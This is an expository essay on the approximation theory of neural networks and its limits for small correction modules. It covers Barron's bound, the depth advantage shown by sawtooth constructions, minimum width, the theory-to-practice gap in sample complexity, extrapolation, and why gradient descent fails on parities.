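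Zhang, Shen and Xu (2026) take this trade to an extreme in *Layer-wise Geometric Approximation Rates for Deep Networks*. Each layer of their network has two sine units, and the rest are ReLU. Each added layer corrects the output of the earlier layers, which stay fixed, and can halve the bound on the average error. For ten inputs and slope 1, twelve layers of 84 units bring the bound below 0.1 with about 80,000 parameters. But a few of the coefficients have to encode the target's averages over 2^80 cells, about 10^24 numbers. Zhang, Shen and Xu acknowledge that such rates may take more bits than are available in practice, and leave open whether training on sampled residuals can reach comparable bounds.

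### Barron's bound

Restricting the target in a different way gives a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, writes the target as a sum of waves, f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) F(ω) dω. The vector ω gives a wave's direction and frequency, and |F(ω)| its amplitude. The quantity that matters is the total amplitude weighted by frequency:

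C_f = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω

If C_f is finite and all inputs lie within a distance r of the origin, then for every n some network with one hidden layer of n sigmoidal units has

mean squared error ≤ (2 r C_f)² / n

This holds for every distribution of the inputs. Unlike the theorems of Cybenko and Leshno, it bounds only the average error.

The proof approximates the target by random sampling. Each wave in the target's Fourier representation varies along only one direction, so a staircase of step units can approximate it. The heights of the steps add up to at most 2r|ω| times the wave's amplitude. The whole target is therefore an average of infinitely many step units, each with a coefficient of at most 2rC_f in magnitude. If n of these units are drawn at random and averaged, the expected squared error is at most (2rC_f)²/n, so some choice of n units achieves that bound. Steep sigmoids can replace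 the steps.

The hidden units have to suit the target. Barron also proved that if n functions are chosen in advance and only the coefficients that combine them are fitted, the worst squared error over the same class cannot fall faster than n^(−2/d). With ten inputs, cutting the error tenfold would take 100,000 times as many fixed functions, whereas ten times as many adjustable units guarantee it. Roughly speaking, the number of directions in which a wave of a given frequency can run grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a fixed list misses most of them. A module that keeps its hidden weights random and trains only the output coefficients therefore loses the guarantee. Barron adds that his result avoids the curse of dimensionality in accuracy, but that nobody had proved that an algorithm could find the units in a reasonable time.

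Many functions satisfy the condition with a moderate C_f. For the Gaussian e^(−|x|²/2), C_f is at most √d. For a function of one weighted sum, g(a·x) with a of length 1, it doesn't depend on d. Sums and products of such functions also satisfy the condition, as do polynomials on a bounded region. For the Gaussian on the cube where every input lies between −1 and 1, r = √d, so the bound is 4d²/n. This guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.01 with four million units for ten inputs and 400 million for a hundred. These are upper limits, and a particular distribution of inputs may need far fewer units, but they grow with the square of d, while the size of a grid grows exponentially.

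The dimension d can still matter through the constant C_f. Barron points out that C_f is often exponentially large in d, typically for functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, though the Gaussian is an exception. For even d, C_f is finite if the partial derivatives of order d/2 + 2 exist and are continuous. That means order 7 for ten inputs and order 2,050 for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and even then C_f may be huge.

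C_f can be infinite for a residual. Functions with finite C_f have a continuous gradient, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps where its units switch on. If the fixed model f is a ReLU network and the target g is smooth, the residual g − f has the same jumps, so C_f is infinite for the residual. The polling argument still applies if the residual is an average of bounded units, because Zhao shows that any such average can be approximated by n of its units with a squared error proportional to 1/n. ReLU units qualify because they are bounded on a bounded region. But the residual of a deep fixed model need not be an average of this kind with moderate coefficients.

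Solutions of certain equations from physics and finance also avoid the curse of dimensionality. Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Residual neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality for semilinear heat equations*, study heat equations with an added reaction term. For one family of starting conditions, slightly more than d⁴/ε³ parameters suffice, up to a constant, so doubling the number of dimensions multiplies the count by about 16. They prove that such networks exist, but not that training finds them.

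### What depth buys

The standard example of a function that favours deep networks comes from Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). Its building block is the tent map on [0, 1], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

τ(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

Two ReLU units can compute the tent function τ, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Since τ(x) covers the full range from 0 to 1 on each half of the interval, τ(τ(x)) has two tents, one on each half. Each further composition doubles the number of tents. Composing 20 copies of τ gives a graph with 2^20 = 1,048,576 straight pieces, and the network that computes it has 20 hidden layers of two units each, for a total of 40 units and 121 parameters. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one bend per unit, so it needs at least 1,048,575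 units and about 3.1 million parameters to compute the same function.

Two hidden layers already help. By Telgarsky's proof, l layers of m ReLU units produce at most (2m)^l pieces, so two layers need at least 512 units each to reproduce the function. Shallow networks also need many units to approximate it, because a function with too few pieces cannot cross the middle of the range often enough. Mukherjee and Talukdar state a general version from 2016, in which a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a network with at most 20 layers would need more than a million to reach that accuracy.

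Sawtooth functions are rare in practice, but deep networks can use them to approximate more common functions. Yarotsky observed that x² on [0, 1] equals x − τ(x)/4 − τ(τ(x))/16 − …, where τ is the tent function, and that stopping after m tent terms leaves an error of at most 4^(−m)/4. Nine terms bring the error below one in a million. The straight-segment construction with one hidden layer would need 512 pieces for the same accuracy. Since xy is a combination of squares, deep networks can also approximate products with few units, and Yarotsky's theorem for smooth targets builds on this.

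Counting linear regions can exaggerate the advantage of depth. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) gives a formula by Montúfar for the number of linear regions that a deep ReLU network can produce. With two inputs, a network with four layers of eight units can produce at least 151,552 regions, whereas one layer of 32 units can produce at most 529. But the deep network has only 249 parameters, so its regions can't all vary independently. It produces them by folding the input space and repeating a pattern, which helps if the target repeats in the same way.

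Depth also leaves the steepness of a function unchanged. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures networks by a norm based on the size of their weights instead of the number of units, and proves that the norm of a sawtooth built from L compositions is at least (2^L − 1)2^L at any depth. For L = 20 that is about 10^12. The deep network has modest weights in each layer, but their effects multiply across layers, so an input change of about one millionth moves the output from 0 to 1. Depth therefore brings little or no benefit for the sawtooth under this norm.

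### Minimum width

A ReLU network with d inputs needs at least d + 1 units per layer for universal approximation, however deep it is. With one output, d + 1 units per layer are also enough if the network is deep enough.

An example shows why d units per layer are too few. The target is 1 at the centre of a ball and 0 on its surface. With d units per layer, and after a tiny adjustment of the weights and the activation function if necessary, every layer is a continuous one-to-one map from d numbers to d numbers. By a theorem in topology, such a map sends the inside of the ball onto an open region, which is a region without edge points. The network's output is a weighted sum of the coordinates in that region, and it has no maximum there because a small move within the region can always increase it. The output at the centre therefore cannot exceed its maximum on the surface, so the error is at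 least 0.5 somewhere.

The minimum width is harder to determine for networks with several outputs, and it depends on how error is measured. According to *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025), the exact minimum is known only for ReLU and its variants. For average error, Cai (2023) found that the minimum for leaky ReLU (ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs) is the largest of d, q and 2, where q is the number of outputs. For uniform error, *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) places the minimum between d + 1 and d + q for leaky ReLU, softplus and several other activation functions.

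Correction modules usually add their output to their input, as residual networks do, and this changes the requirement. A residual network passes on a state of w numbers, and each block adds something to it: x becomes x + W_b σ(W_a x + b_a) + b_b. Zhou, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Minimum Block Width for Universal Approximation by Residual Neural Networks*, distinguish the width w of the state from the number of units inside each block. They prove that one unit per block is enough if the state is wide enough and the number of blocks is unlimited. For a map from 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers, the results are:

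| Network | Width for average error | Width for uniform error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, leaky ReLU | 4,096 | between 4,097 and 8,192 |
| Residual, one unit per block | 4,096 | between 4,096 and 8,192 |

A block in a residual network can be very small because the state carries the information about the input past the block, whereas in a plain network all of that information has to pass through every layer.

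### Small correction modules

The universal approximation theorems concern networks that may grow, but a correction module has a fixed size, which limits what it can approximate whatever its architecture. Sanchez's adapter has 786,432 parameters, or 25,165,824 bits in single precision. The pyramids for eleven inputs need 5^11 = 48,828,125 bits. So no module of this size can approximate every target of slope 1 on more than ten inputs with an error below 0.1, and this one has 4,096 inputs. The weather module of Farchi and colleagues, with 1,214,876 parameters, has the same ten-input limit. Both modules can succeed only if the errors they correct are much simpler than the worst case.

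A good fixed model can reduce the size of the network needed. Zhao gives the cell count for slope ρ as about (ρ/ε)^d, so with ten inputs, a residual half as steep as the target needs about a thousand times fewer cells. But a fixed model can also increase the size needed, because a small error can be complicated. Suppose the true answer is g(x) = x and the fixed model outputs x − 0.05 sin(200x), which is never wrong by more than 0.05. To bring the error down to 0.01, the straight-segment construction needs 159 units for the residual, whereas a single unit computes g exactly without the fixed model.

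A bottleneck also limits which corrections a module can make. Like Sanchez's adapter, the standard module W_up ψ(W_down h) gives the same correction to states that differ only in directions that W_down maps to zero. With 64 units, W_down reduces a 4,096-number state to 64 weighted sums, which leaves 4,032 independent directions of this kind. The module therefore cannot supply a correction that depends on the squared length of h, for example. The state h = 0 and a state of length 1 in one of these directions get the same output but need the values 0 and 1, so the error is at least 0.5 on one of them. A larger network between W_down and W_up would not help, since it would receive the same 64 numbers.

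The output side is limited just as strictly, because every correction is a combination of the 64 columns of W_up, so the module can change the state in only 64 directions. To measure the effect of this limit in advance, one can collect the corrections that a sample of states needs and find the 64 directions that account for as much of their total squared length as possible. No bottleneck of this width can remove the remainder on that sample. If the corrections were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, 98.4% of the squared length would remain.

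Stacking bottlenecks relaxes both limits, as the theorem of Zhou and colleagues implies, but it takes many of them. If k bottlenecks of 64 units are placed one after another at the same point in the model, they read at most 64k weighted sums of the original state. Covering all 4,096 directions therefore takes at least 64 bottlenecks, with about 33.6 million parameters in total, or at least 4,096 bottlenecks if each has one unit. Adapters between the layers of a language model are less restricted, because the fixed layers mix the state before the next adapter reads it.

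A single bottleneck is enough when the correction depends on a few weighted sums of the state and points in a few directions. If it depends on three sums, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its slope is at most 1, then a table with 5³ = 125 cells per output direction approximates it to within 0.1. The other 4,093 dimensions of the state don't add any cells. W_down can compute the three sums, but training has to find them from the examples.

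## What a finite set of examples can determine

A correction module learns from a finite list of inputs and the corrections they need. Infinitely many functions agree with any such list, so choosing one requires an assumption about the target. If the target is assumed to be a polynomial of one variable with n coefficients, its values at n different points determine it, so one sample per parameter is enough. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee the same for neural networks. About 1,000 examples may therefore not be enough to learn a residual that some network with 1,000 weights can match. The term "theory-to-practice gap" comes from the experiments in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*.

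### Weights and samples

The theorem concerns functions that small networks approximate well. For a fixed α > 0, a function on the d-dimensional unit cube with values between −1 and 1 belongs to the class U^α if, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights approximates it with uniform error at most n^(−α). With α = 2, ten weights are enough for an error of at most 0.01, and a hundred are enough for an error of at most 0.0001.

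Here, a method is any rule that picks N inputs, receives the exact value of the target at each, and returns a function. Gradient descent on a network is one such rule, but the definition also includes procedures with unlimited computing time. A method achieves rate β if its error is at most C·N^(−β) for every function in U^α, with the same constant C for all of them. If error could fall as fast with the number of samples as it does with the number of weights, the best β would equal α.

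The answer depends on how one measures error. The L^p error raises the size of the error to the power p, averages over the cube and takes the p-th root. For p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error. Larger values of p give more weight to the worst places, and p = ∞ is the uniform error. In *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner proved in 2025 that

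β ≤ 1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + k)

where k is half the largest number of layers allowed, rounded down. The theorem applies from three layers (two of them hidden) upwards. The last fraction is always below 1, so β is at most 1/p + 1/d however large α is. For uniform error the first term vanishes, and Grohs and Voigtlaender had already shown that the second is then exactly the best possible rate. For root-mean-square error their 2021 bound still allowed rates up to 3/2, and the 2025 theorem lowered this to 1/2 + 1/d.

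To see what the rates mean, set N^(−β) equal to an error of 0.01 and solve for N, which gives N = 100^(1/β). Ignoring constants, a guarantee then takes at least this many samples:

| Number of inputs | Root-mean-square error 0.01 | Uniform error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,200 | 10^20 |
| 100 | 8,300 | 10^200 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 10^8192 |

For 100 inputs, the 2021 bound would have allowed about 22 samples in the middle column. The 8,300 is still only what the exponents suggest, because the constant in the proof shrinks roughly like 4^(−d/2). For 100 inputs that is about 10^(−30), so the proof does not rule out smaller samples in any concrete case. The uniform column is better supported, because the argument about pyramids of slope 1, which gave 9,765,625 cells for ten inputs and an error of 0.1, also works for samples. For 100 inputs and an error of 0.01, it gives 50^100 samples, or about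 10^170, with no constant left out.

For average error, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that some method reaches a root-mean-square rate of at least 1/(2 + 2/α) in any dimension, provided that network depth grows slowly. Again ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about a million samples for α = 2 and about 25,000 for α = 10. Their proof does not give a fast algorithm. When the input is itself a function, such as a temperature field over the globe, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner show that the rate for average error is at most 1/p and that the uniform error does not fall like any power of N.

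### Spikes that samples miss

The proof rests on the fact that a small network can compute a spike too narrow for the samples to hit. Suppose a method has chosen its N points. Around each, draw a cube reaching r = ¼N^(−1/d) in every coordinate direction. Together these cubes fill at most N(2r)^d = 2^(−d) of the unit cube, so at least half of the unit cube lies outside all of them. Choose a point y there and consider

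s(x) = max(0, r − Σ_i |x_i − y_i|)

Because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), this is a ReLU network with 2d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. For 100 inputs it has 201 units and at most 602 nonzero weights, all of size 1 apart from the biases. The function s equals r at y and zero at every sample. The method therefore receives only zeros, as it would for −s, and returns the same function in both cases. Since s and −s differ by 2r at y, the returned function differs from at least one of them by at least r there.

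Choosing each sample based on earlier answers does not help, because those answers are all zero. Random sampling doesn't help either, because any list of points fails at least half the time when the spike has a random position and sign.

The term 1/p comes from the same spike. The spike's height is about N^(−1/d), and the version used in the proof, which is blunter than s, fills about 1/N of the unit cube. Its L^p norm is therefore about N^(−1/d) · (1/N)^(1/p) = N^(−1/d − 1/p).

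The factor α/(α + k) reflects how steep a spike the class allows. If weights may not exceed 1, a network can feed one unit into n copies and add them up to multiply a slope by n, which takes two layers and about 2n weights. With n weights and 2k layers, it can reach a slope of about n^k. The height must stay near n^(−α), because smaller networks, which cannot build the spike, must still approximate it that closely. A spike of height n^(−α) and slope n^k has width n^(−α−k), so its height is its width to the power α/(α + k). Setting the width to N^(−1/d) gives the exponent in the theorem. With unlimited depth, k is infinite and the spikes need not get lower as the number of samples grows.

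*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives an explicit lower bound on the number of samples needed. For networks with d inputs, L layers of up to 3d units and weights no larger than c, guaranteeing a uniform error of 1/1024 takes at least 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)) samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, the networks have about 11,000 parameters and the bound is about 10^160. Much of the bound's size comes from how steep these networks can be, since each layer of 45 units with weights of size 2 can multiply a slope by 90. Restricting the target functions to slopes of at most 1 lowers the bound to about 10^40, which is still infeasible.

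They also looked for such spikes in practice by training networks, in 8,640 runs, to imitate randomly generated ReLU networks with one or three inputs, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. The uniform errors stayed clearly above the average errors, and with one input the uniform errors seemed to level off. The large errors occurred at spikes in the target that lay between samples. In a separate example, a network trained on 1,000 random samples of a wavy function of one variable had an average error of 0.0028 but a maximum error of 0.19.

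### Exact and rounded samples

The spike s depends on the fact that a ReLU unit can be exactly zero over a whole region. A tanh network can't be zero over a region unless it is zero everywhere. In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) proved that for a fixed tanh architecture with P parameters, the exact values at almost any 2P + 1 points determine the network's function everywhere. That is about twice the one sample per parameter that polynomials need.

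The guarantee that finitely many samples determine a tanh network depends on the samples being exact. A tanh network can compute a bump whose tails fall off so quickly that a computer rounds them to zero. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) gives an example using networks with 15 inputs and 12 layers, with 45 units in each hidden layer. By my count, these networks have 21,466 weights and biases, so 42,933 exact samples determine the function. But if the computer treats values below 10^(−69) as zero, even 10^71 samples leave a worst-case uniform error of at least 0.49.

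Nearby functions in the class then differ by 0.5 somewhere, even though their sampled values differ by only about 2 × 10^(−69). The November result allows for this by multiplying every measurement error by a constant that can be enormous.

### What the worst case leaves open

Both kinds of theorem are worst-case results: for every method, some function in the class makes it fail. The same method may do well on nearly all the others, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether the bad behaviour is typical. The spikes are also rare by construction. If there are no large errors on 3,000 held-out inputs from the same source as the training data, a region of large errors containing more than 0.1% of inputs would have had less than a 5% chance of being missed. The test doesn't limit the size of errors in a smaller region, which matters if the fixed model has a rare but serious fault.

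The number of examples needed depends on what is known about the target. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, survey many classical classes for which approximation from samples is nearly as accurate as the best possible approximation, along with assumptions that keep problems with many inputs manageable. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) gives a class of networks and a training procedure that reach nearly optimal rates for certain smooth targets. Training adjusts only the last layer, and the fixed layers imitate polynomials, so the method differs greatly from ordinary practice. For classification, *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves that deep ReLU networks can learn targets with a suitable compositional structure at a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs.

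If a correction depends on three known weighted sums of a hidden state, one well-placed example per cell of the 125-cell table described earlier is enough.

Too few training points can limit accuracy even when the target is simple and the network is large enough. *Exactness at Inference* reports fits of x² by ReLU networks with twelve hidden units. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the network effectively used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places.

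### Beyond the sampled region

So far the method could sample anywhere in the region where its accuracy was judged. In practice, a module often receives inputs from a part of the input space that its training examples didn't cover. Suppose a module r has one input and was trained on examples between 0 and 1. Adding one unit gives the network r(x) + c·max(0, x − 1), which fits the examples as well as r does for every c but differs from r by c at x = 2. More examples between 0 and 1 can't help choose c.

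Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, measure how much a good fit on the training region guarantees on a new region. Their transfer coefficient is the largest possible ratio of the mean squared error on the new region to that on the training region. If the error can be any function, the coefficient is infinite, which they attribute to universality. Restricting the error to weighted sums of fixed features makes it finite, and they compute it as an eigenvalue. If the true and fitted corrections are both straight lines, with training inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] and new ones over [1, 2], the coefficient is 7 + √48, or about 14. A good fit guarantees less when the class is more flexible, and for quadratics the coefficient is about 254.

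Held-out data from the training region can't show whether a model extrapolates correctly. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with 4^(x−1). These agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and have a root-mean-square difference of about 7.5% in between, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. Noisy observations make such a pair hard to tell apart even inside the training region. If two candidates differ by ε there and the noise has standard deviation σ, no test on n examples, including cross-validation, can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n ε/(2σ)) of identifying the true one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 examples, that limit is 69%.

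In the simplest experiment, an MLP with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units learned sin x on [−π, π] with a relative error of 0.3%, but its error on [π, 3π] was 155.9%. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3% on both intervals, because those inputs take the same values on each. This worked because the researchers knew that the target was periodic. A degree-nine polynomial stays within about 1.1% of sin x on the training interval, and if it had been the target, the second network's error outside that interval would have been 99.8%.

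ReLU networks behave more predictably beyond their training data, because they become linear along rays from the origin almost immediately. In the experiments of *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, straight lines fitted to the predictions just outside the training range had an R² above 0.99. Keyulu Xu and colleagues also proved this linear behaviour for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in infinitesimal steps, and showed that the slope approaches its limit at a rate of 1/t at distance t. Trained MLPs accordingly failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. They extrapolated linear targets only when the training examples covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when the training data held one coordinate constant or kept some coordinates negative.

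Six years later, Wei and colleagues found much the same with smooth activation functions. They trained models on one phase of each of five physical systems and tested them on the other side of a phase transition. MLPs fitted the training phase to numerical precision but missed the structure of the other phase, whereas polynomials and kernel methods recovered it. The best method still depended on the problem, and the MLP had the lowest error of all for the temperature profile of a fluid layer heated from below.

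### A correction used on different inputs

Outside its training range, an additive correction can make a model less accurate than the fixed model alone. Suppose the fixed model's residual is 0.1 sin x, so its error never exceeds 0.1, and a ReLU module learns this residual perfectly on [0, π]. If the module continues with the slope it has at π, its output at x = 30 is about −2.7. The corrected model's error there is about 2.6, compared with 0.1 for the fixed model. Fading the correction to zero outside the training range would limit the error to that of the fixed model, provided that one can tell where the range ends.

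A change in the mix of inputs can raise a module's average error even when no new kinds of input appear. Suppose a module has a squared error of 0.0001 on ordinary inputs and 1 on a rare kind that makes up 0.1% of the training distribution. Its average error is 0.0011. If the rare kind grows to 20% of the inputs, the average rises to 0.2, although the module has not changed. The average error on a new distribution is at most the original average multiplied by the largest factor by which any kind of input has become more common. For inputs that were absent from the original distribution, that factor is infinite. This is why Berner and colleagues list changes of distribution among the uses that call for uniform accuracy.

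According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), methods for adapting a model to a new distribution usually need data from that distribution, assume that the training data already cover it, or assume a known causal structure. Collecting new data is often feasible for a correction module, and a few examples from just past the old boundary can distinguish candidate functions that thousands of examples inside it cannot. Automatic warnings of extrapolation error are less dependable. Wei and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates of Gaussian processes, a kernel method, followed the shape of the extrapolation error but understated its size, and *Exactness at Inference* reports ensembles of networks that were confidently wrong far from their training data.

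The problem is acute for modules that read hidden states, because these states have so many dimensions. If a state has 4,096 numbers, a thousand training states span at most 1,000 dimensions. Plain gradient descent changes the weights W_down of a bottleneck module only along states that occurred in training, so in the other 3,096 or more directions these weights keep their random starting values. When a new state has a component in one of those directions, W_down's effect on that component depends on the random initialisation and not on the training data.

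## Whether gradient descent finds the approximating weights

A correction module can be large enough for its task and have enough training examples, yet still learn nothing. The standard example is parity. Given d inputs, each +1 or −1, the parity of a subset S is the product of the inputs in S, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1 and +1 otherwise. When S contains two inputs, this is the task from the first section (output 1 when exactly one input is 1) with different labels.

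### A small network and a few examples are enough

Let |S| be the number of inputs in S, and k the number of those that equal −1. As k goes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, the parity alternates between +1 and −1. Since k is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, a ReLU network only has to draw a zigzag along one weighted sum. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give such a network with |S| + 1 units:

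N = max(0, 2k + 1) + Σ_j 4j(−1)^j max(0, 2k + 1 − 2j), for j = 1, …, |S|

At k = 0 only the first unit is active, and the output N is 1. The output is 3 − 4 = −1 at k = 1, 5 − 12 + 8 = 1 at k = 2, and 7 − 20 + 24 − 12 = −1 at k = 3. The parity of 2,000 inputs therefore takes 2,001 units and about four million parameters.

Identifying S doesn't take many examples either. If −1 is written as the bit 1 and +1 as the bit 0, the output bit is the sum, modulo 2, of the input bits in S. Each example is then a linear equation in d unknown bits, one for each input, recording whether that input belongs to S. Gaussian elimination solves this system. With d + 10 random examples, the chance that a second set also fits them is below 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. For 2,000 inputs, that means 2,010 examples and a few seconds of computing. This method requires knowing in advance that the target is a parity.

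### Why the gradient is almost zero

Shoshani and Shamir remove sampling error altogether by letting gradient descent use the average over all 2^d inputs. Their objective F is minus the average of N(x) times the parity. It is 0 for a network that is uncorrelated with the parity and −1 for one that computes it. For a hidden unit with weights w, bias b and output coefficient a, the derivative of F with respect to w is

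−a · E[p(x) · on(x) · x]

where E is the average over all inputs, p(x) is the parity, and on(x) is 1 if w·x + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Flipping one input in S reverses the sign of p(x), but with random weights on many inputs it rarely switches the unit on or off. The positive and negative terms therefore cancel almost completely.

To measure what is left, let c(w) = E[p(x) · on(x)] for a unit without bias. Shoshani and Shamir prove that if the weights are normally distributed, the average of c(w)² is below 6e^(−|S|/4).

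1. Write c(w)² as an average over two independent inputs x and y. Each pair contributes p(x)p(y) if the unit is on for both, and 0 otherwise.
2. Average over w first. The probability that a random unit is on for both inputs depends only on the angle between them, and equals ½ − arccos(x·y/d)/(2π).
3. Expand this in powers of x·y/d. Every term with a power below |S| leaves out at least one input i in S. The factor x_i y_i then averages to zero, and the term vanishes.
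4. Only powers of |S| and above survive. They are tiny, because x·y/d is typically around 1/√d.

For |S| = 2,000, the typical size of c(w) is below 10^(−108), while an estimate of c(w) from a billion random examples has an error of about 2 × 10^(−5). Some weights give a usable signal, since c(w) can be as large as about 1/√|S| when every weight in S is 1 and the others are 0. But a random start practically never lands near such weights.

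### Training as a random walk

The theorem covers gradient descent with added noise. Every parameter starts at a random value with standard deviation σ, and every step moves against the gradient with step size η and then adds fresh normal noise, also with standard deviation σ. Let n be the width and T the number of steps. If d ≥ 30 and

|S| ≥ 72 ln(6ndσ) and |S| ≥ 72 ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))

then after T steps |F| is below e^(−|S|/18), with probability at least 1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) e^(−|S|/18).

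The proof compares this algorithm with one that ignores every gradient shorter than e^(−|S|/18). The noise makes the two almost indistinguishable. The second algorithm is a random walk until it reaches a point where the gradient is at least that long, which happens with probability at most e^(−|S|/18) at each step. A random walk is very unlikely to end at a network that correlates with the parity.

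With d = |S| = 2,000, the 2,001 units that suffice, σ = 0.1 and a million steps, the two conditions require |S| to be at least 1,058 and 1,874, so both hold. After the last step, F is within 6 × 10^(−49) of zero, whereas the right weights would make it −1. With a step size of 0.1, the probability that this bound fails is about 6 × 10^(−43).

This training differs somewhat from what engineers use, because the noise at each step is as large as the starting weights and the objective is a correlation instead of a squared error. Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result for squared error with a single ReLU unit, but they leave open the cases of wider networks and ordinary gradient descent on small batches. Because of the factor of 72, the theorem also does not apply to parities of a few dozen inputs, which are already difficult in practice.

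In 1998 Michael Kearns proved a broader theorem, which covers every method that sees the data only through averages of limited precision. He called these averages statistical queries. There are 2^d parities, all uncorrelated with one another, so each query can reveal something about only a few of them. Any such method therefore needs exponentially many queries to learn some parity. Gradients are averages of this kind, but Gaussian elimination is not covered because it uses each example exactly. Kearns's theorem allows a method to do well on one particular parity, such as the product of all the inputs, but the 2025 result rules this out for the noisy algorithm.

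Whether gradient descent succeeds can depend heavily on how the starting weights are drawn. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that a ReLU network whose hidden weights all start at +1 or −1 learns the product of d inputs, each +1 or −1, in a polynomial number of steps. Each unit's weighted sum w·x equals d − 2m, where m is the number of inputs that differ in sign from their weights. The product of all the w_i x_i is (−1)^m, so even before training each weighted sum determines the product of the inputs, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. They also prove that with normally distributed starting weights, accuracy stays at chance even after a very large number of steps. In experiments with 50 inputs and three hidden layers, accuracy on new inputs fell as they added more normal noise to the ±1 weights, and starting weights drawn from −2,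 −1, 1 and 2 also failed. The success thus depends on the starting weights matching this particular target, and the builder of a correction module has no reason to expect such a match.

Parities of a few inputs are learnable, but the number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of relevant inputs. For a fixed number k of relevant inputs among d, Abbe and colleagues quote a rate of about d^(k−1) examples. With 2,000 inputs, that is about four million for k = 3 and 16 trillion for k = 5. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one of the bits turns a problem with k = 3 into one with k = 2. A fixed model whose hidden state already contains part of the product can help a module in the same way.

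### Targets that defeat every efficient algorithm

Gaussian elimination can learn parity efficiently, so parity is hard for gradient descent but not for every algorithm. Some other small networks are probably hard for any method to learn. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) consider inputs of d independent normal numbers and a target equal to the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, plus slight normal noise. The width only has to grow a little faster than √(d log d). They prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm could do even slightly better than always predicting the average output, a quantum computer could efficiently solve a lattice problem that is believed to be hard.

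A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of d given vectors. The problem is to decide whether its shortest nonzero vector is shorter than some length t or longer than t by a factor that grows like a power of d. Cryptographers commonly assume that no efficient algorithm can do this, even on a quantum computer. The result depends on that assumption, but it covers every efficient learning method, whereas the theorems about parity cover only particular ones.

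The hard targets are waves that run along a hidden direction, with at least 2√d oscillations per unit of distance. An algorithm that could learn them could also tell such data from pure noise, and earlier work reduces the lattice problem to this task. A ReLU network can reproduce a zigzag wave exactly on any bounded interval, so the difficulty does not come from approximation error. Li and colleagues leave open whether some noise-sensitive method might succeed when the noise is exponentially small. For networks with two or more hidden layers, earlier researchers had proved hardness without any noise, under other cryptographic assumptions.

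### Local minima and flat regions

People often blame failed training on local minima, parameter settings that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. These do occur in small MLPs. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) generated targets with known networks ("teachers") of 2 to 16 hidden units and trained other networks to match them, so a perfect solution always existed. They counted a run as successful if the loss fell below 10^(−18). Runs succeeded less often as teachers gained units. They succeeded most often when the teacher's units pointed in very different directions and half of the output coefficients were negative, and usually least often when the units pointed in similar directions and the coefficients all had the same sign.

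Training failed in two ways. In some runs, a unit's bend moved outside the range of the data, leaving the unit linear or constantly zero on every example. In others, every bend stayed within the data but the units settled into a poor arrangement, such as two units matching the same teacher unit. Extra width does not always solve the problem, since earlier work by some of the same researchers found teachers that students of twice the width rarely matched. A higher learning rate for the output coefficients and a lower one for the biases helped by keeping more bends within the data. Switching to Adam, a popular optimiser, did not raise success rates.

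Learning can be hard even without bad local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, using multiplication and weighted sums instead of activation functions. These networks can compute parities, so Kearns's theorem applies to them. Yet when such a network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum whose parameters are the smallest that compute the same function is a global minimum. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

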